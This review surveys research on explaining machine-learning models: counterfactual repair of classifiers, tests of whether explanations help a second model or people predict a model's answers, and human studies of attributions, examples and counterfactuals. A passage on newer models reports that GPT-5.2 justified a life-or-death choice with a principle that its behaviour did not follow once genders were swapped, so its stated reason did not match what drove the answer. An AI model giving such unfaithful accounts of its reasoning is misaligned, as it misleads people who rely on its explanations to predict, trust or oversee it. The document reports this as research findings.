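Attributions are good at exposing a spurious feature that has a definite location in the input, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attributions can miss other spurious features, including an object's size, a shift in colour or the absence of something. In one of their tasks, a classifier should sort ovarian follicles in microscope images by the number of cell layers around the egg cell, but follicles in one class also tend to be larger. An attribution that highlights the follicle doesn't distinguish between a classifier that uses the layers and one that uses size. A counterfactual that changes the prediction by changing only the follicle's size shows that the classifier relies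 on size.

Bender and colleagues use such examples to repair classifiers, in a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

1. A search alters training images until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A judge compares each original with its altered version and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the judge marks the counterfactual as false, and the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
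4. The classifier trains on the larger dataset, and the process repeats.

A "false" counterfactual still describes the classifier accurately, because the classifier did change its answer. It is useful for the repair because it is wrong about the task.

The table compares CFKD with P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which come from research on correcting classifiers with attributions. It shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and spurious feature. A classifier that relies entirely on the spurious feature gets 50%.

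| Task | Spurious feature | Before repair | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | **94.5%** |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | **79.6%** |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | **79.1%** |
| Cancer cells | Hospital | 55.3% | 72.1% | **81.3%** | 78.7% |
| Follicle type | Size | 65.9% | 76.6% | 79.8% | **83.9%** |

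CFKD did best on four of the five tasks, but the table doesn't show that counterfactuals are better at finding a spurious feature. The researchers gave the two ClArC methods the exact set of images that contained it, so the experiment compares ways of repairing a classifier after someone has found the problem. CFKD also had outside help, because its judge in most experiments was another network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and a developer with a real problem may not have such data. A human judge also improved the classifier for squares, in a version of the task with a weaker correlation. When the judge decided at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

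The result depended heavily on the search method. With DiME instead of the newer search that Bender and colleagues chose, the classifier for squares stayed at 51.1%. So a spurious feature can go unnoticed when the search doesn't produce the right counterfactuals.

DiDAE, a 2026 successor described in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, makes the search up to 2,000 times faster. A large pretrained network turns an image into a list of numbers, in which certain directions correspond to concepts such as rail tracks. DiDAE shifts the numbers along one direction, and a generative model turns the result back into a picture. The judge can assess each direction once instead of every image. On the squares, this worked as well as judging every image, but on blond hair it removed only 21% of the remaining error, compared with 33% for judging each image.

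DiDAE can also look for spurious features that nobody has specified. It first trains a linear student to predict the classifier's output from the concepts. The student's weights, which are much like a feature attribution, provide a list of candidate spurious features. DiDAE then creates the counterfactuals and checks them on the real classifier. It counts a change in the classifier's answer only if the intended concept also moved in the right direction.

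This check made a large difference for a classifier that the researchers had trained to rely on water jets to tell fireboats from lifeboats. The student predicted that 309 images would change class along a direction labelled "hertfordshire", but only 4 passed the check. For the water-jet direction, 92 of 444 passed, so that direction ranked first. After one round of repair, accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 95.5% to 98.1%.

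DiDAE found a previously unreported reliance on rail tracks in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs to distinguish freight train cars from passenger cars. Correcting this reliance raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. However, many of the edits along the rail-track direction rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding or removing rails, and some left no train car. Those images therefore don't show that the tracks alone changed the classifier's answer.

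## Which explanations help a second model predict the first?

Simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers to new inputs. It is a more practical test than the worst-case theorems in the previous section. Researchers often have a second model make the predictions, because it can learn from thousands of examples, far more than the few dozen a volunteer reads.

### Withholding the explanation

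Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, designed a test of this kind for feature attributions:

1. A teacher answers a set of inputs, and an attribution method explains each answer.
2. One student trains on the inputs and the teacher's answers. Another student of the same design also gets the explanations.
3. Both students predict the teacher's answers to new inputs, this time without explanations.

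The score is the simulation accuracy,

A(S, T) = E_x[1{S(x) = T(x)}]

The term in brackets is 1 if student S and teacher T give the same answer to x and 0 otherwise, so its average over new inputs is fidelity, as used in earlier sections. The value of the explanations is the second student's score minus the first's.

In the earlier example, past applicants' credit history was always proportional to their income, so a student could not tell from the bank's decisions alone whether credit history affects them. If the explanations show that it does, the student can reject the formula 2·x1 − 10, which ignores credit history, and may correctly predict that the bank would refuse an applicant at (8, 0).

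Suppose the bank highlights income whenever it approves an applicant and credit history whenever it refuses one. A student who sees the highlight for a new applicant can tell what the bank decided without having learned how it decides. Withholding the highlight during the test prevents this, because the student must then predict the decision from the applicant's figures alone.

Someone could still rig an explanation by listing all the teacher's weights, which a student could copy. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only formats that people can read and use students with different architectures.

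### Highlighted words in film reviews

The main experiment used a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Seven attribution methods each highlighted the 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest scores. The methods often highlighted different tokens. LIME and Integrated Gradients shared only 16% of theirs, compared with the 10% expected from two random selections.

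One of the seven used the teacher's attention weights, which set how much the network uses each token. Most students also had attention weights, so the researchers could add a penalty to the training loss when a student's weights differed from the highlights. The table shows how often students trained this way agreed with the teacher on new reviews.

| Highlights | 1,000 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
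|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Code for the answer | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Attention | **93.9%** | **95.2%** |

The code highlighted the first tenth of each positive review and the second tenth of each negative one. It would score perfectly in a test that showed the student highlights for the new reviews, but this test did not show them, and the code made the student worse at predicting the model.

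These students learned through their own attention weights, which may seem to give attention highlights an unfair advantage. Attention highlights still did well when Pruthi and colleagues trained students to predict the highlights as a second task, which does not require attention weights. But for an older type of network without attention, trained on 4,000 reviews, attention highlights raised agreement from 71.1% to 78.1%, while random highlights raised it to 75.8% and even the code raised it to 77.4%. Much of that student's gain therefore depended little on which words were highlighted, so random highlights seem a fairer baseline than no highlights.

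The ranking of the methods also varied with the student. Across all pairs of students and ways of learning, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LIME ranked first on two older measures, which record how the teacher's output changes when either the highlighted words or all the others are deleted. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME also learns from texts with words removed, which may explain its success on these measures.

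They also tried the test on 30 crowdworkers in three groups. Each worker studied 40 reviews with the teacher's answers and highlights, then predicted its answers to 20 more without highlights. The teacher was wrong about half the reviews, so workers could not do well just by judging the reviews themselves. Average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, though a trial this small could easily miss a real difference. It offers no evidence that people benefit from the highlights that help a BERT student.

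### Training explanations to teach

If a student's score measures the quality of an explanation, one can also adjust the explanation to raise the score. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, do this with two nested optimisations. The inner one trains a student with parameters θ, given an explainer with parameters φ:

θ\*(φ) = argmin over θ of L_sim(student, teacher) + β · L_expl(student's explanation, teacher's explanation)

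L_sim is large when the student's answers differ from the teacher's, L_expl is large when their explanations differ, and β sets the weight of the second term. The outer optimisation then adjusts the explainer:

φ\* = argmin over φ of L_sim(student with θ\*(φ), teacher)

The method computes this loss on other inputs, without explanations, so encoding the answer in an explanation does not reduce the loss. The teacher stays the same throughout. Training a new student after every change to the explainer would take too long, so the method alternates between one training step for the student and one for the explainer.

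A transformer computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, in units called heads, and the explainer learns how much each head should count towards the highlights. The teacher for film reviews had 48 heads, most of which ended up not counting at all. With 500 training reviews, students agreed with the teacher 81.7% of the time without explanations, 83.0% with explanations that averaged all heads equally, and 91.5% with the learned explainer. The gain was much smaller when the task was to sort photographs into 100 classes. With 2,250 training images, the three figures were 81.2%, 82.5% and 83.1%.

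The learned highlights also matched the words people had marked in film reviews better than the equal average did. But the training objective rewards any highlight that helps the student, whether or not the teacher relied on those words. Highlighting "dreadful" might help the student simply because the word is a good sign of a negative review.

### Different tasks, different winners

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer specific questions about a teacher, providing the explanations during both training and testing. One question was whether the teacher's output would rise if a certain feature increased. Another was whether the teacher's training data had a particular fault, with the average age replacing the real ages of some high earners.

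| Explanation | Effect of increasing a feature | Fault in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| LIME | **99.7%** | 75.9% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | **100%** |

The first column is consistent with the previous section. LIME estimates how the output changes near the input, while the sign of a SHAP value depends on the reference. For the fault, SHAP was far better than LIME. Crowdworkers who answered the same questions did much worse than the trained models, but LIME and SHAP were each better on the same tasks as they were with the models. The ranking of explanations therefore depends on the question they are meant to answer.

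### Examples as the explanation

Few of these tests include examples among the explanations. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) does, and it uses GPT-4 to predict how likely a small language model is to answer "yes" to unusual questions about topics such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. For each new question, GPT-4 saw ten similar ones with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer, but no explanation for the new question.

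In one condition, the explanation was the most similar training question for which the model's probability of "yes" differed by more than 0.2. The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better.

| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Contrasting example | 0.09 | 0.08 |
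| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Model's own rationale | 0.10 | 0.10 |

No explanation reliably helped, even though GPT-4 was able to use explanations. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with an artificial linear model, a rough description of its variables cut the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and its exact weights cut it to 0.16.

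The contrasting examples were weak counterfactuals, though. A change in the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 was enough, even though "yes" remained the more likely answer. GPT-4 also already had ten nearby answers, so one more may have added little. Hamman and colleagues' student models did benefit from counterfactuals when they had only eight examples, but those counterfactuals had to flip the teacher's answer.

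### A second question about the same passage

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared attributions with explanations that models write themselves. A teacher model answered two questions about the same Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted the second answer from the first, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Researchers often call the second question a counterfactual even if the answer stays the same, so "follow-up" is clearer.

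The attributions came from a variant of SHAP, which scored parts of the passage by their effect on the teacher's answer. A fixed template then turned the highest-scoring sentence or token into an explanation such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of follow-up answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

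| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | **24.0** | **18.4** | **22.3** |

The three teachers are small models from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

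Some of the gain probably came from facts about the passage. The prompts printed in the paper give GPT-5 mini both questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence may supply the answer to the follow-up. Randomly chosen sentences added 4.5 points for Llama, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence. The attribution did select useful sentences, but they may have been useful for answering the follow-up, whichever model was answering.

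The same applies to the step-by-step reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning includes the statement that the passage does not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. GPT-5 mini doesn't need to know anything about the teacher to predict that the teacher will give no answer.

Hong and Roth tested this by giving GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers:

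| Reasoning from | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | **24.0** | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | **18.4** | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | **22.3** |

Each model's own reasoning helped most in predicting that model, but only by 0.4 to 5 points. Another model's reasoning provided about 90% of the gain on average.

Hong and Roth also ran a version of the test by Pruthi and colleagues, with a 3-billion-parameter student. The top sentence, which had added 10 to 17 points for GPT-5 mini, changed the student's score by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning still helped, by 15.3 points with Llama as the teacher but only 3.3 with Mistral. After-the-fact rationales helped more with Mistral, by 4.3 points. Hong and Roth attribute the different results in the two tests to the difference between using an explanation on the spot and learning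 from it. A simpler reason may be that the student can read the passage, so a sentence copied from it adds no new information.

The gains also depended on which model made the predictions. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini, the gain from Llama's top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from Llama's reasoning fell only to 17.9.

Even the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may be specific to this task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier study by the same researchers, used yes-or-no questions that relied on general knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning improved a weaker predictor's accuracy by 30 points and a stronger predictor's by 15. After-the-fact rationales helped about as much, with gains of 32 and 16 points.

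All of these tests use short answers because the exact wording of a longer text is nearly impossible to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a news summary. Someone who has been told that summaries include the key event can predict that a summary will mention an opening ceremony, but not its exact wording.

### Newer models explaining themselves

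Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the tasks, a model read a description of a person and made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case, with and without its explanation. The similar cases came from real data and usually differed in one or two features. The measure was

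(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the result is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with results from 11% to 37%. To separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the model, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. For the leading models in each family, the result fell only from 30–36% to 28–33%. They conclude from the remaining difference that models have information about themselves that other models lack. This is plausible, but other models' explanations provided most of the benefit.

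For 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

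Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected model behaviour in response to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and predicted whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve when it also received descriptions of the model's internal activity from any of three tools. These descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

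Karvonen and colleagues also tested for self-knowledge by training two small models on the same data about one of them. The model learning about itself predicted no better than the other. This is a reason not to assume that models generally have self-knowledge, but it does not refute the finding of Mayne and colleagues, who used different models and tested written explanations.

As with highlights, researchers have tried to train models to give more predictive explanations. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) produced a gain of 35 percentage points when the prompts contained planted hints, but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They trained models on explanations from their own experiments. On new cases, the resulting explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their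 confident, specific claims about the effects of edits were often wrong.

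## Which explanations help people?

People use explanations for at least two purposes, and an explanation that helps with one can be useless for another. An auditor wants to predict how the bank's model will treat other applicants, while a loan officer wants to make the right decision about the current applicant. If the refused applicant at (4, 2) would have repaid the loan, the auditor should still predict a refusal, but the loan officer should overrule it.

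### Predicting the model's answers

In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on film reviews and tabular data. They tested LIME; Anchors, which states a rule under which the model almost always gives the same answer; a network that classifies inputs by their similarity to prototypes; a series of small edits that moves the input across the decision boundary; and a combination of all four. People clearly benefited in only two cases. LIME helped them predict the model's answers on tabular data, and prototypes helped them predict its answers to edited inputs. The series of edits, the closest of the five to a counterfactual example, had no clear effect.

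*LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) compared examples with feature importance as explanations of a classifier's judgements of house value. The 86 participants looked at forty houses that the classifier had labelled as high or low in value from five features. With each label they saw a bar chart of feature importance, a table of similar houses with both labels, the chart and the table together, or no explanation. They then predicted the classifier's label for another, similar house, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

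| Explanation | Correct predictions | "I understand how it made the prediction" | "It made me more confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.40 | 3.66 | 3.52 |
| Feature importance | 7.20 | 3.92 | 3.68 |
| Examples | 8.83 | 4.07 | 3.98 |
| Both | 8.56 | 4.13 | 3.98 |

The predictions are probably scored out of ten, since there were forty houses and four conditions. People did significantly worse with feature importance than in any other condition, including no explanation. The other three conditions did not differ significantly from one another.

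The chart showed the size of each feature's weight times its value, without a sign. For the applicant at (4, 2), this gives 4 for both income and credit history. A reader can't tell from two equal bars whether a higher income helps, or where the decision changes. Participants complained that it was hard to work out what value of a feature would change the prediction. The result may therefore not apply to attributions that have a sign.

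Rules were better than examples in one respect in an experiment by van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (*Evaluating XAI*, 2021). The researchers asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and that a system was advising them whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw a rule with each piece of advice. For example, a rule might say that the system would have advised a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30 degrees instead of below 10. Such a rule is much like a counterfactual that changes one feature. A second group saw two similar past situations, one on each side of the decision boundary, and a third group saw no explanation.

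All three groups then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations, without explanations, and named the factor that decided the advice. People who had seen rules named the right factor significantly more often than the other groups, but neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice itself. The researchers suggest that the advice may have been too intuitive. People who can already guess that exercise calls for less insulin would gain little from an explanation.

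*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested saliency maps on people with some experience of machine learning. In one task, participants chose between two classifiers meant to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained the worse one on photographs of cars and other vehicles mislabelled as trains and buses. In the other task, participants predicted whether a classifier would change its answer after the researchers blurred a large patch of the photograph. Participants first studied 32 examples of each task.

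Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad or GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Others saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers made with simple rules to point towards the right answer. Some had maps only while studying the examples, and others had them throughout.

| Saliency map | Choosing the better classifier | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
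| SmoothGrad, studying only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, studying only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, studying only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the maps made a significant difference. But each group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a large benefit or harm.

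The participants' written comments are more informative. When the classifier found no train or bus in the original photograph, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, compared with three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps. The maps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern visible in the examples alone.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with two kinds of counterfactual. Point counterfactuals are the usual kind, such as (4, 3), while interval counterfactuals give a range for each feature. For the refused applicant, the ranges could be an income of 40,000 to 45,000 and a credit history of 3 to 3.5 years. The bank approves everyone within these ranges, so the applicant learns that approval doesn't depend on one exact combination.

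In one study, 236 participants worked with a model that predicted Dutch house prices from ten features. Each person saw either SHAP values, point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation. The counterfactuals showed what would have to change for the predicted price to be €50,000 lower. After studying 20 predictions, participants guessed the model's prediction for 20 more houses. The groups did not differ significantly, so none of the explanations measurably helped people predict the model's output.

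### Deciding with a model's help

The same participants had first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while they could see the model's prediction and any explanation they were given. People with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale. The improvement was 0.12 with point counterfactuals and 0.10 with SHAP, and neither was significant. The three groups with explanations did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations.

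*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) is another direct comparison between counterfactuals and SHAP, this one using loan applications. Cau and Spano divided 288 people, most of whom had little experience with loans, into six groups. One group saw only the applications. Another also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four saw all of this plus one type of explanation: three similar applications, SHAP values, a rule from Anchors or three counterfactuals from DiCE. After eight practice applications with feedback, everyone decided on eight more and earned a small bonus for each decision that matched the true outcome.

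SHAP raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.34 and counterfactuals raised them by 0.39. If people would otherwise have been right half the time, this would bring them to 58% and 60%. Neither result met the strict significance threshold the researchers had set, and the difference between the two is negligible. Cau and Spano also tested whether people who enjoy effortful thinking get more out of explanations. They were no more accurate than the others and found the task about as difficult.

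Nearest neighbours have been more successful with photographs. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and some saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images, altered to fool the classifier.

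| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people with neighbours did significantly better than people with GradCAM. In the paper's example of how neighbours help, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, so the neighbours were real lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern the bee-eater lacked. A heatmap often highlights the main object whether or not the label is right. A separate program produced the "main object" heatmap without using the classifier, and this heatmap was about as useful as GradCAM. People therefore seem to have learned little of use about this classifier from the GradCAM heatmaps.

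On images of dogs, both neighbours and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse. When the classifier confuses two similar breeds, the neighbours look almost the same as the dog in the photograph, and most people can't tell the difference. Everyone, even the group that otherwise saw only confidence scores, had seen a short definition and three clear photographs of the predicted class. The experiment therefore measured what the neighbours added to those examples.

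Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning and computer vision researchers. The six who saw neighbours were right 77% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 68% of the time. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance.

Choosing the neighbours differently may solve part of the problem with similar classes. If the prediction is wrong, the members of the predicted class that look most like the new image are the examples most likely to hide the mistake. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, choose typical members of the class instead:

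1. LIME and another attribution method, SAGE, identify the parts of the image that matter for each class.
2. The median of all training images in the class serves as its prototype.
3. The method ranks training images by how closely they match the prototype in the important parts, and shows the best three.

They tested this on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants were unlikely to know. The 98 participants judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong. People shown typical examples were right 70% of the time and took about 13 seconds per image, compared with 65% and 16 seconds for people shown ordinary neighbours. Typical examples mainly helped people recognise mistakes, as both groups agreed with correct classifications about equally often. Since everyone saw examples, the experiment does not show whether either kind was better than none.

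Examples are harder to use when they differ in many ways from the case being explained. Estate agents deal with this by adjusting the prices of comparable houses for each difference. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a model's predictions. It starts from a real example and changes one feature at a time until the example matches the case, showing how each change affects the predicted value.

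For the loan, it might start with an earlier applicant at (5, 3), who scores 1:

| Step | Input | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier applicant | (5, 3) | – | 1 |
| Lower the income | (4, 3) | −1 | 0 |
| Shorten the credit history | (4, 2) | −2 | −2 |

These changes are the same −1 and −2 that SHAP gives with (5, 3) as the reference. The explanation is therefore both an example and an attribution, with a real case as the reference input. With a nonlinear model, the changes depend on the order of the steps. This method uses one order, while SHAP averages over all of them.

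In the main experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries using one to four examples. Those who saw the step-by-step adjustments made significantly smaller errors than the rest and gave narrower ranges for the true value. Adjusting each example in a single step, with a linear approximation of the model, was no better than showing plain examples. Errors fell as the number of examples rose to three, but increased with four.

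People may also have improved simply by copying the adjusted price. The step-by-step adjustments follow the model closely, so each series ends near the model's prediction for the house. Anyone who copied that final price would have benefited from the model's accuracy without understanding anything about the model. In a smaller study before the experiment, one participant said that after a few cases the adjusted prices convinced him and he no longer felt like looking at the steps.

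### Following wrong advice

Overreliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. An explanation that makes every prediction more convincing will increase overreliance, although it also helps people accept correct ones.

Van der Waa and colleagues ran a second experiment with 45 new participants. This time the advice on insulin was wrong in a third of cases, which participants learned from feedback during practice. They then chose the dose themselves in 30 situations. People followed the advice significantly more often when it was explained with rules or examples than when it had no explanation, but neither kind of explanation led to significantly more correct decisions.

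For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified short biographies with a model's help. Feature scores did not improve people's decisions compared with working alone, and led them to accept wrong predictions. With examples, people accepted fewer wrong predictions and did better than either they or the model alone.

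The recordings suggest three reasons why people overrule a model: they already have a strong opinion about the answer, they think the explanation relies on the wrong features, or they see signs that the model is unreliable in this kind of case. The examples in this study were well suited to revealing such unreliability, because they showed the model's prediction and the true answer for two similar cases. Suppose a loan officer learns that the bank's model also refuses an earlier applicant at (4, 2.5), who repaid a loan. That gives the officer a reason to doubt the refusal at (4, 2). The attributions −1 and −2 contain no information about who repays, so the officer can only compare them with their own ideas about lending.

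Differences in what the examples showed may explain some of the conflicting results:

| Experiment | What the examples showed | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Past situations in which the system's advice proved right | People followed the advice more, right or wrong |
| Cau and Spano | The AI's predictions for three similar applications | No measurable effect |
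| Nguyen and colleagues | Real photographs from the predicted class | Better on everyday objects, worse on dogs |
| Chen and colleagues | The model's predictions and the true answers for two similar cases | Less overreliance |

An example can reveal a model's mistake if it contains information that the model's answer does not, such as what happened to a similar borrower. Examples that only show the model being right, or only repeat its predictions, give people little reason to disagree with it. This explanation is tentative because the four experiments differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse than feature scores at helping people decide when to rely on a model.

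Counterfactuals may reduce overreliance too. In the loan experiment, people followed the AI's three wrong predictions 77% of the time, and its five correct ones only 69% of the time. Their decisions were right 52% of the time on average, whereas always following the AI would have made them right 62.5% of the time. In an analysis they had not planned, Cau and Spano found that counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, but that this gain was 0.84 smaller when the AI was right. If wrong predictions were the baseline in this analysis, as the wording suggests, nearly all the benefit came from the applications that the AI got wrong. There were only three of these, so the finding needs a larger test.

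The overall effect of an explanation also depends on how often the model is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose many misclassified photographs. When they recalculated the results for natural photographs in their usual proportions, most labels were correct, and people with neighbours judged 82.9% of the dog photographs correctly. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence scored 81.1%, and people with only heatmaps or confidence scores did worse than the rule. The neighbours therefore hurt people when the test had many errors but helped them when most labels were correct. In the Bayesian Teaching experiment, by contrast, the full explanation helped only if the classifier was wrong often enough.

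### What people like

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In the LEAFAGE experiment, people said they understood the classifier better with feature importance than without an explanation, but they were worse at predicting it. In the first insulin experiment, how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (−0.007). Hase and Bansal found that ratings did not predict which explanations were effective.

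The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Ford and Keane's typical examples improved people's judgements without raising their ratings of helpfulness, trust or satisfaction. Both groups rated explanations of correct classifications above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, and explanations of wrong ones just over 3. An explanation of a wrong classification may look unconvincing because it exposes the mistake, which is when it is most useful. In the loan experiment, people found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP values, but their decisions with counterfactuals were at least as accurate.

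Chen and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people think harder, for instance by slowing them down. People who used these interfaces relied on the AI more appropriately but liked the interfaces less. This is a problem for designers, because users may reject the features that protect them from mistakes.

Some researchers therefore measure trust by what people do. In the last part of the house-price experiment, Röber and colleagues let people choose between their own estimate and the AI's. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a gift card. People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, this difference disappeared and most people in every group chose the AI. Relying on the AI was generally sensible, since people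 tended to make larger errors on their own. But the AI's accuracy was the same for everyone, so the experiment cannot show whether intervals would also make people trust a bad model.

Automatic scores can't replace testing explanations with people. Researchers often score heatmaps by how well they overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the correlations between three such scores and people's accuracy were at most 0.22, and mostly close to zero.

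### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the type of data. People can see at a glance that a bird has the wrong colours, but comparing a loan application with three others means reading 11 features for each. This may be why neighbours helped with ImageNet photographs and had no measurable effect on loan decisions. Zhang and colleagues try to make such comparisons easier with step-by-step adjustments.

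How much an explanation helps also depends on what people already know. They need to know enough to notice that something is wrong, which most could do with birds but not with similar dog breeds. But if they know enough to guess the answer, an explanation adds nothing. In the LEAFAGE experiment, people without explanations probably predicted more than eight out of ten labels correctly, which left little room for improvement.

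Many of the experiments were also too small to settle the question. The table gives, in standard deviations, the smallest true difference between two groups that an experiment would detect 80% of the time. It assumes one score per person and the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Im and colleagues | about 6 | 1.6 |
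| Van der Waa and colleagues | 15 | 1.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | about 32 | 0.7 |
| Cau and Spano | 48 | 0.6 |
| Ford and Keane | about 49 | 0.6 |
| Röber and colleagues | about 59 | 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 82 | 0.4 |

These figures are rough, because most of the researchers used more detailed statistical models and some set stricter thresholds. Real effects seem to be around half a standard deviation or less. On ImageNet, for example, neighbours beat confidence scores alone by about 0.5 standard deviations, and in the Kannada test typical examples beat ordinary neighbours by about 0.4. Most of these experiments would often miss effects of that size.

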